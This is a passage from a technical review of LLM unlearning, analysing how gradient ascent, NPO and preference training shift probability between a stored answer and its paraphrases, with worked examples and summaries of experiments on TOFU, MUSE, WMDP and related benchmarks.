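Machine-learning theorists call this matrix the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two tokens $a$ and $b$ is large when the parameters that move $b$'s logit at $u$ also move $a$'s logit at $o$. Similarity here means overlap in these parameters, and two sentences with the same meaning may have little of it. Ren and Sutherland give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits, where a training step on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label images of a 9 as 4.

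For sentences, every position in the trained answer pushes on every position in the observed answer, and these pushes add up. At the word where a paraphrase departs from the stored answer, the two share a prompt and all preceding words, so $o$ and $u$ are the same and the token-level result applies. At later words the contexts differ, and the push acts only through $\mathcal{K}$. Keeping the probability of "English" after "mainly" at 0.95 amounted to setting that part of $\mathcal{K}$ to zero.

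The formula describes one small training step. To reason about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly on the digit network. Computing the full kernel of a language model takes too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size instead and found that it was also relatively stable.

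### Two opposing forces on a paraphrase

Ordinary fine-tuning shows both forces, with the signs reversed. When training raises the probability of one answer, similarity pulls its rewordings up, while normalisation pushes them down because the trained answer takes a growing share of the total. Ren and Sutherland found that the log-probabilities of rewordings absent from the training data rose slightly at first, then fell as training went on. The log-probabilities of shuffled versions of the same words, which have little in common with real sentences, fell from the start. Ren attributes the reversal to the residual, which shrinks as the model becomes confident in the trained answer, making the upward pull too weak to offset the loss of share.

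In unlearning, similarity pulls the paraphrases down and normalisation pushes them up. To compare the two, treat whole answers as options in a single softmax, using the numbers from the tree: 0.57 for the stored answer, 0.285 for the paraphrase and 0.145 for everything else. Let $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of any push on the stored answer's logit that also reaches the paraphrase's logit, and the reverse. The decomposition then gives the change in the paraphrase's log-probability after one small ascent step:

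$$\Delta \log \pi_{\text{paraphrase}} \approx \eta\,(0.43 - 0.47\,\kappa).$$

The 0.43 is the gain that softmax alone would give, and the term with $\kappa$ is the reduction due to similarity. The paraphrase gains unless $\kappa$ exceeds 0.91. If the paraphrase had started at 0.05 instead of 0.285, with the difference going to unrelated answers, the bracket would be $0.15 - 0.44\,\kappa$, and the paraphrase would lose at any $\kappa$ above 0.34. A likely paraphrase can therefore gain at a similarity where an unlikely one would lose.

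Repeating the step with $\eta = 1$ gives the following probabilities for the paraphrase.

| Steps | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 0.6$ | $\kappa = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

With no shared parameters, the paraphrase gains nearly all the probability that the stored answer loses. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the paraphrase's probability rises for three steps and then falls. By then the stored answer has less probability left to lose, while the push against it keeps growing and lowers the paraphrase too. The length of training therefore matters as much as the similarity. A method whose push fades early, as NPO's does, could leave the paraphrase near its peak probability.

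The single number $\kappa$ is a simplification, since a real kernel has a different value for each pair of positions and tokens. Two sentences may share parameters strongly at the word "English" but weakly at their openings.

### Rewordings of a rejected answer

Preference training lets us observe both forces directly in real language models, because DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with about 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and ChatGPT's rewordings of each.

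The probability of the rejected answer fell fastest. Its rewordings also fell, though more slowly, even though DPO never trained on them. Rewordings of the preferred answer fell more slowly still. Suppression therefore carries over in part to other wordings. The rewordings became more likely relative to the rejected answer but still lost probability, contrary to what the conjecture about unlearning would suggest.

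Similarity does not explain the whole fall. In a run with ten epochs of ordinary training before DPO, the probability of scrambled word sequences that resembled neither answer also dropped much faster once DPO began. The token-level analysis predicts this general fall when the target is already unlikely, as rejected answers often are. A memorised answer becomes unlikely only after some unlearning, so the experiment is a better guide to the late stages of unlearning than to its first steps.

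Ren and Sutherland also measured where the lost probability went. They fed the model the preferred answer word by word and recorded the highest next-token probability at each position. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. In ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probability of the trained answer rose more slowly, from −130 to −90. Ren repeated the measurement with random words in place of the preferred answer, and the top tokens gained probability there too, so the concentration was not confined to text like the training answers.

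Each of these top tokens is the model's best guess after text it did not write, so together they do not make up a paraphrase. Ren points out that, strung together, they need not be fluent or even grammatical. The measurement shows that the distributions sharpened, but not whether an answer sampled from the model would have meant the same as the rejected one.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues use a different term, likelihood displacement, for when preference training lowers its loss but the average log-probability of the preferred answers also falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. These labels nearly reverse for unlearning, because moving probability to another phrasing of the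 same content is harmless in preference training but is the failure that unlearning needs to avoid.

Their experiments contain both outcomes. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" on single prompts, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. The same word in lower case or with a space in front, which is about as small as a paraphrase can be, was among the biggest gainers. This shows that near-copies of an answer can absorb its probability, but it is weaker evidence about answers that training is meant to suppress, because DPO was meant to make "Yes" more likely.

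A larger experiment had the opposite result. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from a chat model, then trained the model with DPO to favour refusals. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training raised the probability of one refusal and lowered that of the other. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. The models would have kept refusing if the probability of the suppressed refusals had moved to other refusals. Suppressing one refusal had instead made others with the same meaning less likely, including those that training was meant to make more likely.

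Razin and colleagues' explanation uses a form of the similarity term. If only the output layer is trained, $\mathcal{K}(o,u)$ reduces to the inner product of the model's hidden vectors at the two positions, times the identity matrix. When that inner product is positive, training that lowers a token's logit in one context also lowers it in the other. They report that in Llama-3-8B more than 99 per cent of the inner products between different answers in UltraFeedback were positive.

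They built a score from these vectors by taking the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden vectors and subtracting the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They then trained models on subsets of 512 examples chosen at different levels of the score. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, with no exceptions across the levels. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the fall.

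For unlearning, this means that suppression probably always reaches a paraphrase to some degree, but similarity of wording poorly predicts how much. The refusal result is still an extreme case. Refusals to different prompts tend to share phrases, so each training pair probably also affected the refusals to other prompts. A forget set with one sentence per fact repeats phrases less.

### Two meanings of "squeezing"

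In Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, the most likely token other than the target gains probability, whatever its meaning. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, use the term in the same sense for reinforcement learning. They argue that the model's already dominant answer absorbs the probability taken from penalised ones. They trained a mathematical language model on up to 10,000 questions and tested whether any of 128 sampled answers to a competition problem was right. The success rate did not keep rising with training, which fits their account but could have other causes, such as problems that were too hard for the model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, also describe a single dominant output, in models that take images as well as text.

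Li and colleagues use the term more broadly, to mean that probability moves into a region of likely answers, most of which have the same meaning as the stored answer. Their claim is about whole answers, many of which can gain probability at once, and it concerns meaning as well as probability.

The two senses agree in the early steps, when every alternative opening gains probability and a whole group of paraphrases can gain together unless similarity prevents it. They differ once the stored wording has become unlikely. In Ren and Sutherland's sense, probability should then concentrate on one opening, and a paraphrase that begins with any other word should lose probability even though it states the same fact. Many phrasings of the fact can remain likely if that opening is "She", but if it is "I", as in "I don't know", the same concentration removes the fact.

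Ren also reports that Razin and colleagues object to the token-level account. They argue that a one-step analysis cannot explain preference training, where upward and downward pushes can cancel. Their objection is weaker for gradient ascent and NPO, which have no upward push.

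## What happens to the probabilities while a real model unlearns?

In the simplified calculations, a paraphrase can gain probability, lose it, or gain at first and lose later. Li and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which of these happens in a language model. Both used the TOFU task of forgetting 10 per cent of the authors. In one they rated how close the model's answers stayed to the stored answers after unlearning, and in the other they followed the probabilities of individual answers during training. They used three Llama 3 models on TOFU, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but do not specify which one produced these results.

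### Answers after NPO and after retraining

Of the three likelihood bands in the previous section, the LLM judge rated the top one, the most probable 20 per cent of the original model's answers, closest in meaning to the stored answers. It also rated answers from a model unlearned with NPO and from the retrained model. The NPO model's answers were only slightly further from the stored answers than the top band, and closer than the middle band (20 to 60 per cent). The retrained model's answers were considerably further away.

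Li and colleagues explain in their slides that a lower similarity score in their chart means a closer match. But on the scale in the paper's prompt for the judge, 5 means identical meaning, so the result holds only if they converted the scores before plotting them.

The retrained model matters here because many TOFU answers are easy to guess. Li and colleagues print seven replies from Llama 3.1 8B after NPO as further evidence of surviving knowledge, but most would be weak evidence on their own. One question asks how Wei-Jun Chen's childhood in Taipei inspired his work, so a reply that mentions Taipei only repeats the question. India is a reasonable guess for the setting of Rajeev Majumdar's novels. In the most convincing case, the model correctly named a book by Xin Lee Williams, "The Village That Vanished", although the title does not appear in the question.

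A retrained model would make the easy guesses too, so if NPO's answers are on average closer to the stored ones than the retrained model's are, guessing can't explain the difference. But the comparison alone does not show that probability moved to those answers, because a model that had barely changed would also give answers similar to the stored ones.

### Following the likely answers through training

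In the other experiment, Li and colleagues recorded the log-probabilities of the same three bands while they trained the model with GA and NPO. Ten per cent of TOFU is 400 question-answer pairs, so a run with their standard settings of 32 pairs per batch and ten epochs takes about 130 updates.

Both methods at first raised the log-probability of the likely band above its level before unlearning, while suppressing the stored answers. This increase rules out the idea that the model had barely changed. The band stayed high under NPO, but under GA the gain later disappeared, which Li and colleagues attribute to updates so aggressive that they damaged the whole model. The early rise contrasts with preference training, where Ren and Sutherland saw rewordings of a rejected answer lose probability, probably in part because rejected answers are often unlikely from the start.

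The curves track answers that were likely under the original model, regardless of their meaning. The top band was closest to the stored answers on average, but it can still contain sentences that name the wrong language or city. A rise in the band is therefore evidence that paraphrases gained probability, but it does not measure that gain directly.

The curves also don't show the total probability of the fact. If each curve is an average of log-probabilities, it can move in the opposite direction to the total. Suppose a band held two answers with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.001, and training changed them to 0.1 and 0.01. The average log-probability would rise from −4.3 to −3.5, while the total would fall from 0.201 to 0.11.

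The Hsiao Yun-Hwa example shows how much the missing total matters. TOFU's probability score, which Maini and colleagues normalise for the length of the answer, fell from 0.98 to 0.06 for her stored sentence. If the sentence has about twenty tokens, its full probability fell from about 0.67 to less than $10^{-24}$, and the combined probability of all other answers rose from about 0.33 to almost 1. The model's greedy reply after unlearning was one of these other answers, and it named English. It is unknown whether the probabilities of all answers that name English add up to 0.9 or 0.3, but sampling a few hundred replies and counting those that name English would give an estimate.

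### Why NPO's push fades

The first section gave NPO's gradient as the gradient of GA multiplied by a weight $W$. To derive that weight, let $r$ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

For one answer, the NPO loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$. The original model is fixed, so only $\pi_\theta$ changes during training. Writing $r^\beta$ as $e^{\beta(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_0)}$ shows that its slope with respect to $\log \pi_\theta$ is $\beta r^\beta$. The chain rule then gives

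$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

This is $W$ with the numerator and denominator divided by $\pi_0^\beta$. The loss for GA is $\log \pi_\theta$, so its slope is 1 however unlikely the answer has become. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gives NPO's factor in another form, as a sigmoid of $\beta \log r$, which approaches 0 when $\log r$ is large and negative.

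The constant $\beta$ decides how soon that happens.

| How much less likely the answer is | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.5 | NPO, β = 1 | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 1 |
| $10^{10}$ times | 0.18 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1 |
| $10^{20}$ times | 0.02 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1 |

Li and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$, from 0.05 to 1. On the twenty-token estimate, the stored sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa had become about $10^{24}$ times less likely. At that point, NPO's push against the sentence is about 12 per cent of its initial strength at $\beta = 0.05$, below 1 per cent at 0.1, and practically zero at the two larger values. So with most of these settings, NPO had almost stopped training on this sentence while the model was still naming English.

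The ratio $r$ also covers the whole answer, so every token in it gets the same weight. In the first section's example, cutting only the opening token's probability made a stored answer 95 times less likely. If that happened to the sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the downward push on "English" at $\beta = 1$ would fall to 2 per cent of its initial strength, even though "English" would still be as probable as before in its position. Any effect that suppressing "English" might have had on paraphrases through shared parameters would weaken too. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the problem.

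The previous section's example with three whole answers shows how the fading push affects a paraphrase. The table compares GA with NPO at $\beta = 1$, using the same step size and $\kappa = 0.6$, so 60 per cent of any push on the stored answer reaches the paraphrase.

| Steps | GA: stored answer | GA: paraphrase | NPO: stored answer | NPO: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
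| 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The paraphrase's probability rises at first under both methods, as the likely band's did in Li and colleagues' experiment. GA then pushes it down quickly, while NPO leaves it substantial. But NPO follows almost the same path as GA, more slowly. After five steps of GA, the stored answer has a probability of 0.08 and the paraphrase 0.28, and NPO reaches nearly the same point after seven steps.

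So the high band under NPO may be a stage that would end with longer training, though the fading push could make this very slow. Li and colleagues also used a linear learning-rate schedule, which usually shrinks the rate towards zero by the end of a run. That would flatten the curves whichever loss was used.

### Why GA breaks the model

In the three-answer example, GA lowers the paraphrase's probability because suppression carries over to it, which is what unlearning should do. In the fall that Li and colleagues measured, GA damaged the model more generally, making paraphrases of the forgotten answers unlikely along with everything else. After GA, Llama 3.1 8B replied "always always always" to questions from the forget set and the retain set, questions about real authors, and general-knowledge questions, such as which city the Acropolis is in.

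The fixed-feature analysis does not predict this outcome, because in that analysis continued ascent at one position moves probability to that position's runner-up, which differs from prompt to prompt. When a single word takes over after every prompt, including prompts that unlearning did not train on, it suggests that the parameters shared by all prompts have changed.

GA keeps changing those parameters because its updates don't shrink as training continues. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a proof by Garg and colleagues that GA drives the logits in a transformer's feed-forward layers towards infinity, which makes the weights and gradients grow without limit.

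The fading weight may not be the only reason NPO avoided this. Li and colleagues list a retain weight among the settings they tuned for NPO, but not for GA. If the tracked runs used the same setup, the NPO runs also had a loss term that rewarded the model for keeping its other answers intact. Experiments on a different benchmark suggest that the choice of retain term, or the learning rate that goes with it, can matter as much as the choice between GA and NPO.

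### The five most likely tokens

In *ReLearn*, a paper that proposes training a model on substitute answers, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the five most likely candidate tokens before and after unlearning. Unlike bands of whole answers, this shows which tokens gain probability. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 2B on the privacy part of KnowUnDo, a benchmark whose question-answer pairs GPT-4 wrote to imitate sensitive real-world content, then made each model unlearn some of the pairs.

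In the original Llama 2 model, several candidate tokens had substantial probability. After NPO, the token that had ranked second ranked first. After GA, the probability had scattered over random tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a "probability seesaw". They say training first lowers the top token's probability, raising that of other likely tokens, and then suppresses those too. But they compared the end points of two different methods and did not follow a single run through both steps. The sequence is still plausible because NPO follows the same path as GA more slowly.

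Softmax and the logit gradient predict that the second-ranked token will gain probability, but they don't predict the scattering. If the second-ranked token loses probability too, either the push must be reaching it through shared parameters or the model must be breaking down in general. The top-five lists are not enough to tell which.

Gemma's original distribution had a single peak. Unlearning lowered the peak and left the probability spread more evenly over random tokens. The simple analysis does hold here, provided the other tokens were all unlikely to begin with. Suppose the stored token has a probability of 0.99 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.01. For the stored token to fall to 0.01, its logit must drop by about 9 relative to the rest. The other logits rise by the same total amount, so each of the thousand gains roughly 0.009. Even a token that started out twice as likely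 as the others gains only about 0.018. No runner-up has enough of a lead to take over, so the distribution stays flat.

A flat distribution at the start of an answer gives paraphrases no special advantage. If Gemma's result is typical of strongly memorised answers, the squeezing effect should be weaker for them than for answers the model can already phrase in several ways. One position in two models is too little evidence to tell whether it is typical. Both models had also just learned invented facts through ten epochs of fine-tuning, as TOFU models do. The distribution for a fact that appeared in many wordings during pre-training may start with several peaks.

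### When NPO collapses too

A promoted token does not always begin a paraphrase. The GA and NPO models in this comparison both had a retain term and used SURE, which updates only the parameters most relevant to forgetting. When asked how fans could reach Priya Gupta, the original Llama 2 model gave an email address and a home address. After unlearning with either GA or NPO, the model replied "at at at at". The second most likely token had become the most likely in the token distribution that Xu and colleagues examined, but the NPO model's reply here was neither a sentence nor a paraphrase of the address.

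Their wider results show that NPO's behaviour varies with its training setup. They combined GA and NPO with two retain terms. One was ordinary training on the retain set, and the other was a KL term, which penalises the model when its predictions on that set move away from the original model's. GPT-4o rated the fluency of replies to forget-set questions from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues also calculated a forgetting rate, which counts a reply as forgotten if it contains few of the key names and details or contradicts the stored answer. The results below are for Llama 2 7B Chat without SURE.

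| Model | KnowUnDo: fluency | KnowUnDo: forgotten | TOFU: fluency | TOFU: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 2% | 4.88 | 3% |
| GA, ordinary retain training | 1.01 | 100% | 1.03 | 100% |
| GA, KL term | 1.20 | 100% | 1.03 | 100% |
| NPO, ordinary retain training | 1.12 | 99% | 1.25 | 100% |
| NPO, KL term | 4.65 | 82% | 3.76 | 68% |

GA collapsed in every case. NPO collapsed almost as badly with ordinary retain training but stayed fairly fluent with the KL term. The KL term may not fully explain the difference, because the fluent version also trained at a lower learning rate, half that of the other version on KnowUnDo and a third on TOFU. A lower rate would leave the model at an earlier point on the same path.

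The fluent NPO models also forgot less. On TOFU, about a third of their replies still counted as remembered, compared with none for the version that collapsed. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that NPO's answers stay close to the stored ones, but limits that finding to runs in which the model can still write. The forgetting rate counts gibberish as forgotten, so a collapsed model gets a nearly perfect score.

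## When does forgetting one wording remove the others?

Whether suppressing an answer also suppresses its paraphrases depends largely on the similarity term $\mathcal{K}$ in the decomposition of a training step. That term depends on the model's parameters as well as the two texts, so the same two sentences could be very similar in one model and barely similar in another that learned them differently.

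Several experiments have varied the wording while keeping the fact the same. None measured $\mathcal{K}$, but they show when suppression spreads to other wordings, and with what side effects.

### The order in which a model learns two wordings

For *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 unsafe prompts, each asking how to make something harmful without the police noticing. Each prompt had three responses. R refused, C agreed to help and began "To make", and U agreed to help and began "You can try the following steps". Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the three responses in separate stages, in all six possible orders. They then unlearned only U with GA for 20 epochs and tracked the log-probabilities of all three.

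This experiment varies the answer's wording and leaves the question alone, so C could gain what U loses.

U became less likely in every order. The orders' effects on C began to differ after the fifth epoch and clearly differed by the tenth. The last column of the table gives the prediction from softmax alone, assuming that the response learned last is the most likely one when unlearning begins.

| Order of learning | C after unlearning U | Softmax alone |
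|---|---|---|
| R, C, U | survived | C gains |
| C, R, U | survived | C gains |
| U, C, R | fell below the refusal | C tends to lose |
| U, R, C | fell below the refusal | C gains |
| R, U, C | survived | C gains |
| C, U, R | survived | C tends to lose |

C fell in the two orders where the model had learned U first and survived in the other four. The predictions come from Ren and Sutherland's results for a single softmax. If U is the most likely response, every other response gains probability at first. If C is the most likely, it gains probability as the leading alternative. C tends to lose probability only when the refusal dominates.

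Softmax alone correctly predicts the outcome for four of the six orders. In the order U, R, C, the model learned C last and should have favoured it, yet C fell along with U. Similarity can explain that if unlearning U lowered C by more than softmax raised it. Similarity can't explain the order C, U, R, where C survived although softmax already predicted a loss. Perhaps the most recent response was not the most likely one in that order.

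Six runs on 40 prompts are weak evidence. If two of the six orders had lowered C by chance, the probability that they were the two beginning with U would be 1 in 15. The responses are only openings and contain no instructions, so the experiment measures whether reluctance to help spreads from one phrase to another. The repetition of phrases across prompts may have helped suppression spread, as it may have with the refusals that Razin and colleagues studied.

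A larger experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the idea that training order matters. They trained five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on instruction-tuning data, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics and about 4,500 refusals to unsafe questions, with the refusals placed first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals for one epoch with GA, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. Their forgetting score is the average fall in log-probability over the refusal sentence and 20 rewordings such as "I'm unable to assist", so it mostly reflects wordings that unlearning did not target.

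In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the score was lowest when the refusals had come last. For Llama 3.1 8B under GA, the average log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when they had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. The most extreme result was for Qwen2.5 14B, where GA raised the average by 0.86 when the refusals had come last. An average doesn't show which phrases rose, but the increase is consistent with probability moving from the suppressed sentence to its rewordings.

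Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. They also found pairs of models that gave nearly the same probabilities to the forget set and the retained data before unlearning, but then diverged. So starting probabilities do not fully determine the outcome. The similarity term may explain the rest, since it can differ between two models with the same predictions.

### Why order can matter even without a change in similarity

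For a much simpler model, Yu and colleagues proved that training order matters. They considered linear regression with more parameters than data points, trained on two datasets in either order. GA on the squared error of $k$ forget examples then changes the gap between the two models' weights, $\Delta\theta$, as follows:

$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M_U)^t\,\Delta\theta_0, \qquad M_U = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U.$$

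$X_U$ holds the inputs of the forget examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ counts the steps. Each step adds $\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top(X_U\theta - y_U)$ to the weights. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the targets $y_U$, which leaves the formula. Every step multiplies the gap by a factor above 1 along the directions that the forget inputs span. With a factor of 1.1, the gap is 117 times larger after 50 steps.

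The two models' predictions eventually differ so much that at most one model can be close to the retrained model. Any method that uses only the forget set and ignores the training history has this problem, because it treats both models alike. Yu and colleagues do not extend the claim to methods with a retain term.

In a linear model, the similarity between two inputs is their inner product, which training cannot change. The order matters here only because the two models start with different errors on the forget set, and gradient ascent makes larger updates where the error is larger. The exponential growth probably doesn't carry over unchanged to language models, because the error in a softmax prediction never exceeds 1, while the error in a squared-error model can grow without limit.

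### Unlearning from a paraphrase of the original

The experiments so far suppress a sentence the model has learned and then examine its paraphrases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*. They had the model paraphrase each forget-set passage, unlearned the paraphrase, and then tested what the model still knew of the original. The passages have no questions attached, so the study varies the wording of the text to suppress, which serves as the answer, and keeps the test questions the same.

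The similarity term is symmetric, since $\mathcal{K}(o,u)$ is the transpose of $\mathcal{K}(u,o)$, but the push differs. A memorised passage gets little push at first because the model already gives its words high probability, while an unfamiliar rewording gets more. Suppression should therefore spread more easily from a paraphrase to the memorised original than the other way round.

On MUSE's Harry Potter task, Wang and colleagues applied NPO with a retain term to a 7-billion-parameter model.

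| Forget set | Recites original text | Answers questions on the books | Answers questions on retained text | Privacy leakage (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Original passages | 0.0 | 1.2 | 57.2 | −42.1 |
| Rewritten passages | 0.06 | 0.0 | 50.7 | −53.4 |

Unlearning the rewritten passages almost completely stopped the model from reciting the originals. It also removed more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, and it barely changed the privacy score, which measures how easily an outsider can tell that the books were in the training data. By that measure, suppressing a paraphrase did not remove the trace left by the original wording. The near-zero scores on questions about the books may also be lower than those of a model retrained without the books, which could probably guess some of the answers.

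For the hazardous biology questions in WMDP, one experiment used RMU, which pushes the model's internal vectors for the forget text towards a random direction and keeps the vectors for other text in place. Accuracy fell from 63.9 per cent to 32.3 per cent when the model unlearned the original passages, and to 31.4 per cent when it unlearned rewritten ones. MMLU accuracy stayed near 57 per cent either way. The two unlearned models' sets of wrong answers overlapped by more than 93 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent if their errors had been independent.

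That agreement may be less impressive than it looks. The sample continuations that Wang and colleagues print from their unlearned models are strings of symbols and line breaks. Two such models might give the same answer letter for most questions, and then their errors would overlap whatever they had forgotten. RMU also does not lower the probability of any particular sentence, so its result is weak evidence about where softmax moves probability.

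Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of forgetting to the words that rewriting leaves unchanged. An LLM judge picked out the biological terms in each passage, and the rewritten versions kept 94.5 per cent of them. For example, the rewrite of a passage on vaccines reordered the sentences but kept the list of diseases, which included measles, hepatitis B and rabies. RMU worked about as well on the biological terms alone as on whole passages, and hiding a random 30 per cent of the tokens weakened it only slightly.

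Shared terms would give two texts a larger similarity term if the model processes those terms in similar ways. This fits with Razin and colleagues' finding that the number of edits between two texts is a poor predictor, since an edit count gives a word like "the" the same weight as the name of a disease. But shared terms are not sufficient, because NPO left "She mainly writes in English" in place even though it contains the key word of the stored answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The Harry Potter passages, by contrast, are long and numerous, so unlearning them affects the same names in many contexts.

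### Facts learned in one wording or several

Real facts usually reach a model in more than one wording. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether that makes them harder to remove. They extended two sets of invented facts: TOFU and a set of 862 family and biographical facts about 100 people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". They fine-tuned each model on either one wording per fact or three, which GPT-4o had produced. The family facts are reworded as plain sentences with no question, while in TOFU both the question and the answer are reworded.

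The unlearning method was either GA or a task vector. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget data, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting parameter change from the original model. Each method was applied to the exact training text, one new wording or several new wordings, giving six configurations. The main test used wordings that the model had not seen in fine-tuning or unlearning, so any fall in the score on forgotten facts means that suppression had spread to a new wording.

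Wu and colleagues varied the strength of unlearning and plotted the score on retained facts against the score on forgotten ones. The area under the curve is 0.5 if both scores fall at the same rate, and higher if the score on forgotten facts falls faster. They computed it with and without adjusting for each model's starting score. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on the family facts, and Llama 2 7B on TOFU. Models that had learned three wordings did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, and in 39 of 48 when the test used the training sentences themselves.

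All the exceptions came from the adjusted areas, and most came from Llama 3 8B. The unadjusted areas favour models trained on three wordings partly because those models know the facts better to begin with. Before unlearning, Llama 2 gave the missing word in a reworded family fact an average probability of 0.68 if it had learned three wordings and 0.47 if it had learned one.

These results may not be enough to conclude that a fact learned in several wordings is easier to forget. In the 2026 conference version of *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu and colleagues used several wordings for only the facts to forget, or for only the facts to keep. The table shows the adjusted area for GA on one new wording.

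| Model and facts | One wording for all | Several for forgotten facts only | Several for retained facts only | Several for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, family | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B, family | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B, family | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B, TOFU | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Learning facts in several wordings made the forgotten ones harder to remove in all five rows. The overall benefit came from the retained facts, which survived unlearning better when learned this way. The difficulty of removing the forgotten facts agrees with the three-answer example earlier in the report, in which a likely paraphrase could gain probability at a level of similarity where an unlikely one would lose it.

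The benefit is also small in absolute terms. When GA had brought Llama 2's score on the forgotten family facts down to 0.1, its score on the retained facts was 0.16 after learning one wording and 0.15 after learning three. GA did suppress the forgotten facts in new wordings, but it also suppressed most of the retained facts.

The other obvious remedy is to add wordings to the forget set. On the family facts with one wording each, adding three new wordings instead of one raised the area by 0.01 to 0.04 under GA and by 0.02 to 0.07 with task vectors. On TOFU, the extra wordings made no difference under either method.

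### Changing the question

When the question changes, suppression can spread only through shared parameters. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They used claims from papers in a public pre-training corpus, so the model had probably been trained on them before any fine-tuning. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote up to eight questions on each: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a stated reason explains an assertion. Paul and colleagues split the questions on each claim into two halves, unlearned one half and tested both. The questions differ in wording and format, and the form of the expected answer changes with the format.

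The table gives error rates for OLMo 3 7B on questions drawn from computer science papers, with 536 in each half. All three methods include a retain term.

| Method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6% | 11% |
| Gradient difference | 42% | 11% |
| NPO | 18% | 10% |
| SimNPO | 30% | 10% |

Errors rose sharply on the questions used for unlearning but did not rise on the others. Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress answers to particular questions without removing the claim from the model.

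After gradient difference, the model got 68 of the 101 true-or-false questions wrong in the half it had unlearned. A model that had forgotten the claims would guess and get about half wrong, so a 67 per cent error rate suggests that it had learned to give the opposite answer. Because only two answers are plausible, probability that leaves "True" has to go to "False".

In the other half the model got none of the 101 wrong, but this may not show that it retained every claim. In the example that Paul and colleagues print, the two true-or-false questions on a claim are a true statement and a false one. If the split regularly put the true statements in the unlearned half and the false ones in the other, a model that had only learned to answer "False" would get every question in the other half right. The multiple-choice and fill-in questions are safer evidence, though the gap is smaller. Across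 both types, the model got 26 per cent wrong in the unlearned half and 12 per cent in the other.

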